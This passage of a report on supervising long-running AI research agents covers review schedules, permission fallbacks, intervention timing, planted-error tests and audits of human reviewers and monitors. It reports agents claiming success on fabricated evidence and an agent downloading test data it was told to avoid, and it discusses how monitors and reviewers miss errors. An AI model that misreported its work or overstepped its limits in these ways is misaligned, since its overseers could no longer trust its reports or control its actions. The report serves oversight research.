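A supervision system can also learn from the reviewer when to pause. AutoResearchClaw, the 23-stage research system, has a feature called SmartPause that estimates the system's uncertainty at each stage and pauses for a person when the estimate passes a threshold. The threshold adapts to the person's past decisions, so the system pauses more often at stages where the person frequently overrides it and continues alone at stages where the person nearly always approves. Liu and colleagues compared seven schedules of human input but didn't isolate the effect of SmartPause.

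Software that learns to skip review at stages where people almost always approve saves time if they approve because the work is good, but they may also approve because they miss errors. Suppose an agent's grading rule is wrong in 20% of runs and the reviewer catches 13.6% of the bad rules. The reviewer then overrides 2.7% of all the rules and approves 97.3%. At another stage, only 3% of the agent's choices are wrong and a careful reviewer catches 90% of them, so the override rate is also 2.7%. The two stages have the same approval rate, so software that uses only approvals would learn to skip review at both.

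The mistake is also hard to reverse, because once the software stops pausing at a stage, it gets few new reviewer decisions that could reveal the error. Its uncertainty estimate may not help either, since an agent can be quite sure of a bad grading rule.

People also loosen supervision by hand. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Almost half of command-line users have written rules that approve some commands automatically, and most of those rules are broad enough to allow practically anything. Claude Code's auto mode now ignores the broadest of these rules.

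A team that wants to learn from approvals could count only thorough reviews, such as those where the reviewer opened the script or graded some answers independently. It could also review a minimum share of runs at every stage, perhaps one in ten chosen at random, so that the software keeps getting evidence about stages where it would otherwise skip review.

### Returning control after repeated blocks

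Claude Code has a much simpler fallback rule. It brings back approval prompts after the classifier has blocked the agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session. The rule doesn't require estimating uncertainty or training a policy, and it doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own work.

On long runs, a limit on total blocks is more likely to pause a healthy run than a limit on consecutive blocks. If the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless commands, three wrong blocks in a row would be very rare, but a run of 2,000 commands would have about 20 in total. A healthy overnight run could therefore reach the total limit and wait until morning for a person. For long runs, a limit on blocks per hundred commands would work better than a limit on the total.

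Approval prompts are also probably not the best fallback, since people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did in Anthropic's study. People may pay more attention when they know the agent has just had commands blocked, but the study didn't test that. It would probably help more to stop the agent, show the supervisor the blocked commands together, and ask what the agent was trying to do. Three attempts to delete the same directory are easier to judge as a group than one at a time.

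### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

A team can adjust supervision within a run, through cadence and the fallback rule, and also from one run to the next. Guidance on AI agents increasingly recommends that developers start with strict approval requirements and relax them only when an agent's record shows that it is reliable. Developers probably more often relax them because the approval prompts become annoying.

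A convincing record takes a long time to build. To be 95% confident that an agent makes fewer than one consequential error per 100 hours, a team whose reviewers catch every error would need 300 hours of work without one, or 25 runs of 12 hours. The team would need 50 clean runs if reviewers caught 50% of errors, and about 184 if they caught 13.6%. Few teams will complete that many similar runs before they switch to a new model, and the old model's record is only weak evidence about its successor.

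An agent's record is also evidence only about the kind of work that produced it. An agent that has launched 50 training jobs without trouble has earned some freedom to launch the next one, but those launches are almost no evidence about whether it can decide what counts as deception. Even a long record is a poor reason to remove the check on actions that can't be undone, such as deleting other people's training jobs, because the harm from a single failure could outweigh all the time saved by skipping reviews.

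## Choosing the moment to intervene

On any schedule, some reviews will turn up something that looks wrong. The supervisor then has to decide whether to intervene at once, wait, or leave the agent alone. Many apparent mistakes do no harm, and agents often correct the others themselves, so finding one isn't always a reason to intervene.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how often an apparent mistake lowers an agent's chance of success. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent and restarted the agent many times from different steps to estimate its chance of success from each one. Four AI models also read the runs and marked the first mistake in each. At 67% of the marked steps that the researchers tested, the agent's chance of success did not fall. Two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also each marked a mistake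 in eight of ten successful runs. A human reader raised far fewer false alarms on successful runs, but the chance of success also did not fall at five of the ten steps tested from that reader's labels.

People can also struggle to judge which actions deserve an intervention. For *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators marked where someone should step in during a 56-action run in which the agent had solved the problem without help. One annotator at first flagged 53 of the actions as needing clarification, and had to start again with clearer instructions that interventions should be rare.

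### Weighing action against delay

In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed that software should step in to help a user only when the expected benefit of acting exceeds that of holding back. The same rule works for a person supervising an agent. If p is the probability that a problem is real, D the loss that acting now would prevent, and c the loss that interrupting would cause, the supervisor should act when pD is greater than c.

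Suppose eight hours into the deception run, the supervisor notices that many of the trained model's answers are very short. They may be refusals that the grader counts as honest, or the model may have become more concise. Stopping the agent to find out takes half an hour. If the grading is wrong and nobody acts until the final review, the agent will have to redo four hours of work. Checking now is therefore better than waiting if the chance that the grading is wrong is above 0.5/4, or 12.5%.

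The supervisor may also be able to wait for better evidence. Suppose the agent will print a breakdown of the answers in an hour, which will show whether the rule is bad. Waiting loses an hour of work plus the half-hour stop if the rule is bad, and nothing if it is fine. The table gives the expected hours lost under each choice, leaving out the time to fix the rule, which is the same in every case.

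| Chance that the rule is bad | Check now | Wait an hour for the breakdown | Wait until the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Waiting an hour is the best choice as long as the chance of a bad rule is below a third. This is only because the breakdown is due in that hour and could change the supervisor's mind. Otherwise, waiting would just add to the work at risk. Waiting is also riskier when the agent is about to do something irreversible. If it were about to delete the raw answers, and replacing them would take six more hours, the expected loss from waiting at a 30% chance of a bad rule would be 2.25 hours instead of 0.45.

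Shen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to restarts. Under their rule, a supervisor restarts a run when a fresh attempt with the remaining budget is more likely to succeed than the current one. They calculated that this would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, assuming that nobody restarted a run that was going to succeed. Restarting wherever a model had marked a mistake lowered the success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points. In 240 real restarts at the calculated moments, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. But finding those moments took about 331 extra runs for every failed run, so a supervisor can't do this live and has to guess the probabilities.

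### How long to let an agent try

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,403 errors by agents that operate computers and websites. Without help, agents corrected 55% of their errors in tasks that mixed desktop programs with a browser, and 33% in web tasks. The median correction took two steps in the mixed tasks and three in the web tasks, although one took 78.

A short wait is therefore informative. In the first group, at least half of the corrections came within two steps, so an error that has lasted longer has at most about a 38% chance of being corrected, down from 55%. Advice can also arrive too late. *Wink* (2026), which describes a system for correcting coding agents, reports that some agents had already recovered by the time the advice reached them.

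Duan and colleagues didn't try any interventions, so their results can't show whether stepping in would have worked better. Their figures also suggest that correcting most errors isn't enough. Agents that corrected all their errors completed 60% of tasks, but those that corrected only some completed 18%, about the same as those that corrected none (21%).

Waiting can also mean missing the chance to help. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7 and was past recovery by about step 12, but the first visible sign of failure typically came around step 16. In the median run, only one step separated the error from the point where the agent could no longer recover. An AI monitor that read the runs as they unfolded flagged fewer than 9% of failures before that point.

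A supervisor can still be in time after a run is "past recovery", because the term only means that the agent didn't recover by itself. In one run, a command to enter the project's folder failed silently at step 2, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues put the point of no return at step 6, but a person who noticed at step 22 could probably have moved the files in a minute.

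They also found that successful recoveries took a median of five steps, while unsuccessful attempts took 12. For a visible problem, such as a crash, a reasonable rule is to intervene after five or ten steps, or sooner if the next step could do damage. Waiting won't help with the bad grading rule in the deception run, because the agent doesn't know there is anything to fix.

### Neglect benevolence

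Research on robot swarms offers another reason to wait. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) uses the term "neglect benevolence" for the idea that a swarm may perform better if it is left alone for a while to settle after a command. Work on neglect time usually assumes the opposite, that a robot does worse the longer a person ignores it.

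In one experiment, 21 people guided 40 simulated robots around a field to find targets. Each robot slightly misread every command to change direction. The robots then repeatedly adjusted their headings to match their neighbours', so the swarm gradually converged on one direction, but a new command caused new misreadings.

Everyone did the task three times: with no delay, with a ten-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

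| Average per person | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectedness of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found (of 40) | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

The delay made people give fewer commands, and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues see this as considerable support for neglect benevolence. The experiment shows that patience can leave a swarm more settled, but people didn't find more targets, even when the prediction made up for most of the harm from the delay.

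Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* that this effect, in which delaying a command improves the result, exists for a class of linear systems, and they gave a method for calculating the best moment for a command. Suppose a swarm would need 60 seconds to reach a new formation if commanded immediately, but only 20 seconds if commanded after a 30-second pause. Pausing gets the swarm there in 50 seconds. A 60-second pause can't help, because the swarm could already have arrived by then. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* that people can learn to get close to the best timing. Displays that show how closely the robots agree can help.

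The idea applies only partly to research agents. An agent halfway through fixing a crash may have changed two files out of three, and new instructions could leave it with code that matches neither plan. Early results from a training job can also look bad and then improve. In both cases the problem tends to fade with time, as disagreement in a swarm does. A wrong assumption in the analysis doesn't fade, and more work comes to depend on it the longer it goes uncorrected. Before deciding to wait, a supervisor should be able to say which problem they expect to resolve without intervention.

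### Five moments in a run

| Moment | What the supervisor can see | Cost of a change | In the deception run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan approval | Intentions but no results | Very low | The plan may not mention refusals |
| Before an expensive or irreversible step | Whatever the step depends on | A delay | The agent is about to start training or delete files |
| A natural break | The finished output of one stage | Low if nothing depends on it yet | The answers have grades, but the agent hasn't compared them |
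| The first sign of drift | Incomplete evidence | Disrupted work, often for a false alarm | Many answers are oddly short |
| The end | The whole result | Possibly most of the run | The report says that deception has halved |

It is easiest to change an agent's direction when approving its plan. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) recommends plan approval for long tasks because people tune out repeated prompts, and reports that users usually most want a say in the overall strategy. But a plan can't show what the trained model will do, so later checks are still needed. AutoResearchClaw's results also suggested that early checks can't replace later ones.

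For the bad grading rule, the natural break after grading is probably the best of the five moments, because the refusals exist by then and no conclusion depends on the grades yet. Breaks also suit the supervisor, since experiments on people doing computer tasks have found that interruptions are less disruptive between subtasks than in the middle of one. An agent doesn't get annoyed or need time to remember what it was doing, so these results apply most directly to the agent's requests for review, which can usually wait until the supervisor reaches a break in their own work.

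Discovering a problem only at the end of a run wastes work, and the final report may hide the problem. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence, and it usually started doing so at or after the point of no return. A supervisor who waits for the final report should check the evidence behind it.

### What timely intervention took in a biology laboratory

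In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe fieldwork with biologists and computer scientists testing agents on ordinary laboratory analysis. They argue that people can intervene in time only if they know what the agent can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and have enough control to change it.

In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

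Another test was to work out when a fly's legs were on the ground. The lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, first plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has already gone wrong, and a biologist can see this at a glance before the agent labels any movements.

Some errors aren't visible in the plot. For example, Python numbers the first item in a list 0 and MATLAB numbers it 1, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks plausible.

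A similar aid for the deception run would be a running count of honest, deceptive and refused answers. After training, a supervisor could see within seconds that 200 of the 800 answers were refusals, but only if somebody had thought to count refusals separately. Reading ten raw answers takes longer but doesn't require guessing the problem in advance.

The laboratory team reviewed completed runs, so the fieldwork has no example of anyone stopping an error during a run. It does suggest that preparation matters more than speed. Ryo could judge the plot quickly because he knew how flies walk and had chosen a display that would reveal a fault.

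### Who stops whom

Agents can also pause on their own. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the agent paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, whereas people interrupted only slightly more often.

The agent stopped for different reasons than people had for interrupting it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%), to ask for passwords or other access (12%) and to get approval (11%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). In another 14% of cases, they had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. Claude assigned these categories, so the exact shares are uncertain.

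Letting an agent decide when to stop and ask is convenient because nobody has to watch for the right moment, but the agent can ask only about questions it has recognised. If it never occurs to the agent that a refusal might not count as honest, for example, it won't ask. People can catch such errors if they are looking. Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations but acknowledges that Claude may still stop at the wrong moments.

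A supervisor can write some of what they know into the agent's instructions as conditions for stopping. An instruction such as "stop if more than 5% of answers are neither clearly honest nor clearly deceptive" would probably have paused the deception run, because a quarter of the trained model's answers were refusals. Having software count the answers is safer, because the stop then doesn't depend on the agent's judgment.

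### When the agent keeps working during a review

A well-timed intervention can still fail if the agent keeps working while it waits for a response. Suppose the agent submits its grading script for review, then ten minutes later edits it to handle an unusual answer. The reviewer approves the version they read, but the agent runs the new one. Or the reviewer rejects the script after the agent has already graded all 800 answers and started writing the report.

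*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes safeguards against this kind of race. A review that only records a rejection may leave the agent free to continue, so software has to block the next step until a person approves it. Each approval should apply to one exact version, and any edit should cancel it. Reassigning work creates a similar danger, because the first agent may not detect that it has lost the job. Jarmak's solution is to number each assignment and have the shared system reject changes that carry an old number. The same method would stop an agent from overwriting a script that its supervisor has taken over.

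While it waits for a decision, the agent can sometimes do work that the decision won't affect, or continue in a separate copy that it discards if the answer is no. If it asks for approval of a plan at 11 pm and gets an answer at 8 am, it could do nine hours of provisional work. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, and at that rate about five and a half of those hours would be useful on average. Provisional work must not include anything irreversible. Halting the agent must also stop whatever it has started, since a training job on shared computers may keep running after the agent stops.

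### Advice, replacement, takeover or halt

Interventions differ in how much control they take from the agent. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of a self-parking car. The driver can pause it while children pass, take the wheel to avoid a tree, or make it turn earlier than usual. Each change is temporary, and the car then resumes, which it would not do after an emergency stop. If a person keeps having to make the same correction, Herrmann recommends changing the system.

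| Problem | Intervention | In the deception run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent lacks a fact or doesn't know what the team prefers | Advice | Tell it to report refusals separately |
| One step is wrong but the rest is sound | Replace the step | Correct the rule and have the agent regrade the answers |
| The agent keeps failing at something the supervisor can do | Take over, then hand back | Repair the crashed training job by hand |
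| The next action may cause damage | Pause | Block a deletion until someone finds out who owns the files |
| The whole approach is wrong | Halt and start again | Replace test questions that don't measure deception |

Advice disrupts the work least, but an agent may accept it without fully carrying it out, as often happened under Cadence. A supervisor should therefore also check the agent's next output. Discarding a step is more forceful and does more harm if the reviewer is wrong.

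*Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that checks each action before a coding agent takes it, then allows the action, sends the agent back with advice, or pauses for a person's input. It is trained to intervene only when this is likely to improve the final result, and it pauses only when the agent needs information, permission or a preference that a person has to supply. It raised task completion by up to 14% on a benchmark of 50 tasks. Good moments to intervene were hard to identify even with hindsight, and people who checked the proposed training examples of interventions rejected a quarter of them.

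Whenever a supervisor intervenes, the team should record who did what. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that starts to drop an object before a person completes the lift. Counting the whole attempt as a success would reward the action that went wrong. Similarly, if a supervisor fixes the grading rule and the deception run ends well, the team should still log a consequential error by the agent. Otherwise the team will underestimate the agent's error rate and may give it more freedom than that rate justifies.

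## Testing whether the chosen supervision works

If a supervisor rarely intervenes, approves nearly everything and logs no errors, the agent may be excellent or the supervisor may have stopped reading. Suppose a team carries out the deception run ten times, for 120 hours in total. An agent that makes one consequential error per 20 hours would make six, and a reviewer who catches 13.6% of them would report about 0.8 on average. A perfect reviewer would report the same number if the agent made one error per 147 hours. The team can't tell from its log which situation it is in, but in the first, about five errors remain in the results.

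Asking reviewers how sure they are doesn't help much. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) showed this in the experiment with 36 people overseeing a coding agent, some of whom saw evidence of a defect but misread it. In a smaller study before that experiment, people realised only afterwards that they had accepted plausible work without checking it properly.

Some patterns in the log are warning signs. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer as the work gets more complex. But reviewers also get faster with practice, so these patterns don't prove that they are missing errors. To find out what reviewers miss, a team has to plant errors or search thoroughly for ones it doesn't already know about.

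### Planting known errors

Airports have long tested their security staff with planted threats. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the machine shows that the threat was fictional, and the screener inspects the bag again without the added picture. If the screener misses the threat, a message appears, as Hofer and Schwaninger describe.

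*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of data from one European airport, which projected images of threats into X-ray images of bags. The 728 screeners saw 1.2 million of these projected threats, in about 2.9% of bags. The airport also sent people to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners, who found 79% of the items. A screener's odds of finding a smuggled item were almost 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in their score on projected threats. Projected threats therefore measure a real skill but overstate it, because screeners found a larger share of them than of the smuggled items.

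Part of the reason may be that some planted threats look fake. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports that about one projected image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. It estimates that the effect was small, and that the airport's miss rate would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8% without the badly aligned images. Familiarity with the images may matter too, since hit rates at Buser's airport rose over the four years while many of the stored pictures stayed the same.

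Planting also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. People find a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Airports insert fake threats into X-ray images partly to keep screeners alert. This helps while the planting continues, but the measured catch rate may not hold once it stops.

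*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies measure the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. It reports that outside testers have tried this on the monitors, but that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the human reviewers. (Anthropic's 1,053 testers were answering approval prompts, which is a different job.) It also warns that such tests probably overstate how often flaws are caught in real work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

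Planted research errors have proved hard to find. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises three trials in which journal reviewers found, on average, two of eight planted weaknesses, about a third of ten major errors, and 2.6 of nine errors. In the second trial, 68% of reviewers didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) gave eight scientists an hour to find errors planted in a paper that an agent had written. Four of them had only the paper and the code. They reported 21 problems between them, one of which matched a planted error. The other four also had an AI "audit agent" that could search the project's saved records, and they found 3.5 planted errors each. The groups were tiny, and the planted errors contradicted the code or the logs, which an audit agent should be good at finding. Some of the 20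 unmatched problems may also have been real errors in the agent's paper.

A planted-error test also needs to include sound work, to measure how often reviewers wrongly reject it. In a small test of *MatHarness*, the agent system for materials science, a plain language model caught two of four planted flaws but rejected all four sound cases. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) used 12 programs, each in a clean and a flawed version, and fixed the set before testing its AI auditor. The auditor caught 10 of the 12 defects and accepted all 12 clean versions. In both misses, a technical fault had stopped it from returning a report, so it helps to check what caused each miss before blaming the reviewer.

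Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 51% to 91%. Catching 75 of 100 would narrow the interval to between 65% and 83%. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 projections per screener to roughly separate strong screeners from weak ones, and they recommend more if the score has consequences for the person. Few research teams will get near that number, so they should use the results to judge the arrangement, not to rank reviewers. Ranking would also invite two problems Mitchell and colleagues raise, which are that the testing is workplace surveillance and that people may start working to improve their scores.

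Collecting 20 planted errors would take about 690 reviews at the airport's rate. Planting an error in one review in ten would cut this to 200, but it would also make errors more common than they really are, so a team should treat the result as optimistic.

### Making planted errors realistic, then removing them

The most realistic errors to plant are ones the team's own agents have already made. Another method, used in medical training, is to break reporting guidelines on purpose. For *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, researchers did this ten times in each published paper they used and kept the full list in a separate file. A team that reuses an old project should remove anything that would let reviewers recognise it.

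| Error | How to plant it in the deception run | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data leakage | Copy 40 of the test questions into the training data | Comparing the two files |
| Collapsed conditions | Have the untrained model supply half of the "after training" answers | Identical answers before and after |
| Unsupported conclusion | Keep "deception has halved" but delete the sentence about refusals | Reading the graded answers |
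| Bad grading rule | Count evasive answers as honest | Grading a sample by hand |

Real cases suggest these tests are fair. DiscoveryAgent, for example, downloaded test data it had been told to avoid. A deleted caveat may be the hardest problem to spot. Queen and colleagues removed a report's warning that the same data had been used both to choose a model and to score it. All three AI auditors of that report missed the change, although the evidence was still in the project's records.

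Anyone who plants an error to test a reviewer should also change everything else the error would have affected. For example, a reviewer who finds leaked questions but scores that don't reflect the leak may suspect that the error was planted.

A planted error that stays in the project would be worse than no test at all. This procedure keeps it out:

1. Save a clean copy of the project and a digital fingerprint of every file (a short code that changes if the file does).
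2. Plant the error in a second copy that only the reviewer sees. The agent never works from this copy.
3. Have a colleague keep the list of planted errors and confirm that each would change the conclusion, and that the reviewer has what they need to find it.
4. After the reviewer gives a verdict, reveal the error, cancel any approval and have them review the clean copy, as airport screeners do with the bag.
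5. Compare the fingerprints to confirm that no altered file has reached the project, and delete the altered copy.

Nobody should use the result until the last step is complete. If the test involves a dangerous command, the team should plant only the text of the request and have software discard the command even if the reviewer approves it.

Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever encounter fictional threats may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it didn't add one. For the same reason, the colleague with the list of planted problems should not tell a reviewer that a problem wasn't planted until the reviewer has investigated it.

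### Auditing work that nobody flagged

Planting errors tests supervision only on the kinds of error that somebody thought of. To find other kinds, a team can take a random sample of finished work that nobody flagged and examine it in depth, for example by rerunning the analysis from the raw data.

If a share p of the pieces of work contain an error, the chance that n random audits all find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 audits, that chance is about 5% when p is 1%, so after 300 clean audits the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the pieces contain an error. After n clean audits, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, so 30 clean audits give a limit of about 10%. If one of the 300 audits finds an error, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

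All this assumes that the audit catches every error in the work it examines. If it catches half, 300 clean audits give a limit of 2%, and if it catches 13.6%, the limit is about 7%. Even careful audits miss errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a comparison in which an agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims, and a third check of the disagreements found that both had made errors. A team can estimate its audit's catch rate by planting errors in some of the audited work.

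It also matters what the 1% is a share of. If the team audits single scripts and each run has 40, an error rate of 1% per script means about a third of runs contain an error.

Random audits can't rule out rare problems in very large amounts of work. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and that people read about 50 of those. Reading flagged transcripts can't show what the monitors missed. If people instead read 50 random unflagged transcripts a week, they would have read 300 after six weeks. Even if they found no problems in those 300, about 1% of all unflagged transcripts could still have one. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so 1% would be at least 500,000. Research teams are in a better position, because an error in one run out of 20 is common enough for audits to find.

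### Running similar projects under different schedules

Planted errors and audits show how much the current schedule misses, but not whether another would do better. To compare two schedules, a team can assign similar projects to them at random and keep the model, instructions and reviewers the same. Someone who doesn't know which schedule each project followed then audits the results. The team compares the number of remaining errors, the reviewer hours and the total time.

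This takes many runs. Suppose 45% of runs contain an error, as in the deception run, and one schedule catches half of these errors and the other three-quarters. The team would need about 170 runs per schedule for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planting one error in every run reduces this to about 58 per schedule. Running each project under both schedules and comparing the results project by project, as Jarmak advises for evaluations in general, would usually reduce it further, because differences between easy and hard projects then cancel out.

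Jarmak also warns that one run is only one sample. Queen and colleagues compared a model that DiscoveryAgent built alone with one it built under a scientist's direction. The model built under direction did better on 134 of 217 protein datasets, which is good evidence that it was the better model. But each model came from a single research run, so the result is weak evidence that a scientist's direction generally helps.

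Another option, which needs no new agent work, is to use recorded runs with known errors. Some reviewers see a recording in two-hour pieces and others in four-hour pieces, and no reviewer sees the same run twice. However, this can't show what the agent would have done after a correction.

Teams can also set a target reliability and compare the human effort needed to reach it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases for one and 29.6% for the other.

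### Recording who was in control

Most of these comparisons depend on a good record of what people did. In MatHarness, people could act only through logged messages and approvals, so nobody could steer the agent off the record. Its developers divide human interventions into two parts:

H = H_cap + H_run

H_cap counts one-time corrections that become permanent rules, and H_run counts the oversight that every new run needs. Of the 16 interventions in the case study, four were one-time corrections, such as the rule about which processes the agent may stop. The other 12 were the original objective, two changes of goal and nine approvals. By this count, the next project should need about 12 interventions. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single project, and a correction that has to be repeated belongs in H_run. The count gives a quick approval the same weight as an afternoon of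 debugging, so a team should also record how many minutes each intervention takes.

A falling number of takeovers can be misleading too. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, an October 2026 survey, notes that fewer takeovers can accompany more oversight, because people may spend more time on corrections, labels, audits or approvals. Suppose a supervisor takes over ten times in January, for half an hour each time, and spends two hours on audits. In June they take over twice, again for half an hour each time, and spend nine hours on audits. Takeovers have fallen by 80%, but the supervisor's total time has risen from seven hours to ten.

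For each intervention, the log could look like this:

| What to record | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Who acted | The agent until 14:10, the supervisor until 14:40, then the agent |
| Why control changed | The supervisor noticed many refusals during a planned review |
| What the reviewer examined | The grading script and 20 answers |
| Reviewer time | 20 minutes of review, 30 of correction |
| Timing of the error | Arose in hour 2, noticed in hour 8, corrected in hour 8.5 |
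| Origin | Genuine, not planted |

The timing matters because a problem can continue after it is detected. In an OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

### The deception run, tested

The team's reviewers had found six errors in 240 hours of past work. Assuming they had caught half of all errors, the team estimated one error per 20 hours and calculated that the best interval between reviews was 2.1 hours. Over the next 200 reviews, a colleague plants 20 errors and the reviewers catch 15.

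With a catch rate of 75%, the six errors found now imply eight in total, or one per 30 hours, and the interval formula gives 3.5 hours. Across the 95% interval for the catch rate, the formula gives between 2.2 and 4.5 hours. The team settles on three hours, which would be at most 9% worse than the best choice anywhere in that range. A run now needs four reviews instead of about six.

The average doesn't show that the reviewers caught all 12 leaks and collapsed conditions but only three of the eight bad grading rules and unsupported conclusions. They would probably miss the same errors again if they reviewed more often. The team therefore has the reviewer grade 20 answers by hand before seeing the agent's grades, and plants new errors to test whether this helps.

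At the new rate, a run contains 0.4 errors on average. If each review has an independent 75% chance of catching an error, about one run in 30 will end with an error that nobody caught. If reviewers always miss the same quarter of errors, about one run in ten will. The team begins auditing finished runs at random to learn which assumption is closer to the truth.

It also writes down in advance what would justify a change. It will move to reviews every four hours if all of these hold:

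- Reviewers catch at least 32 of the next 40 planted errors (a 95% interval from about 64% to 91%), and at least half of each kind.
- Thorough audits of 30 random runs find at most one consequential error. A team that leaves an error in one run in 30 would pass about 74% of the time, and a team that leaves one in ten would pass about 18% of the time.
- The model and the kind of project stay the same throughout.

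It will go back to reviews every two hours if any of these happens:

- Reviewers catch fewer than six of ten planted errors. Reviewers who still catch 80% would fail this test about 3% of the time, and reviewers who have slipped to 50% would fail it about 62% of the time.
- Someone finds a consequential error in a result that the team has already used.
- The team switches to a new model or a new kind of project.

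If reviewers fail the planted-error test because they are overloaded, the team will give them fewer agents to supervise before it shortens the interval.
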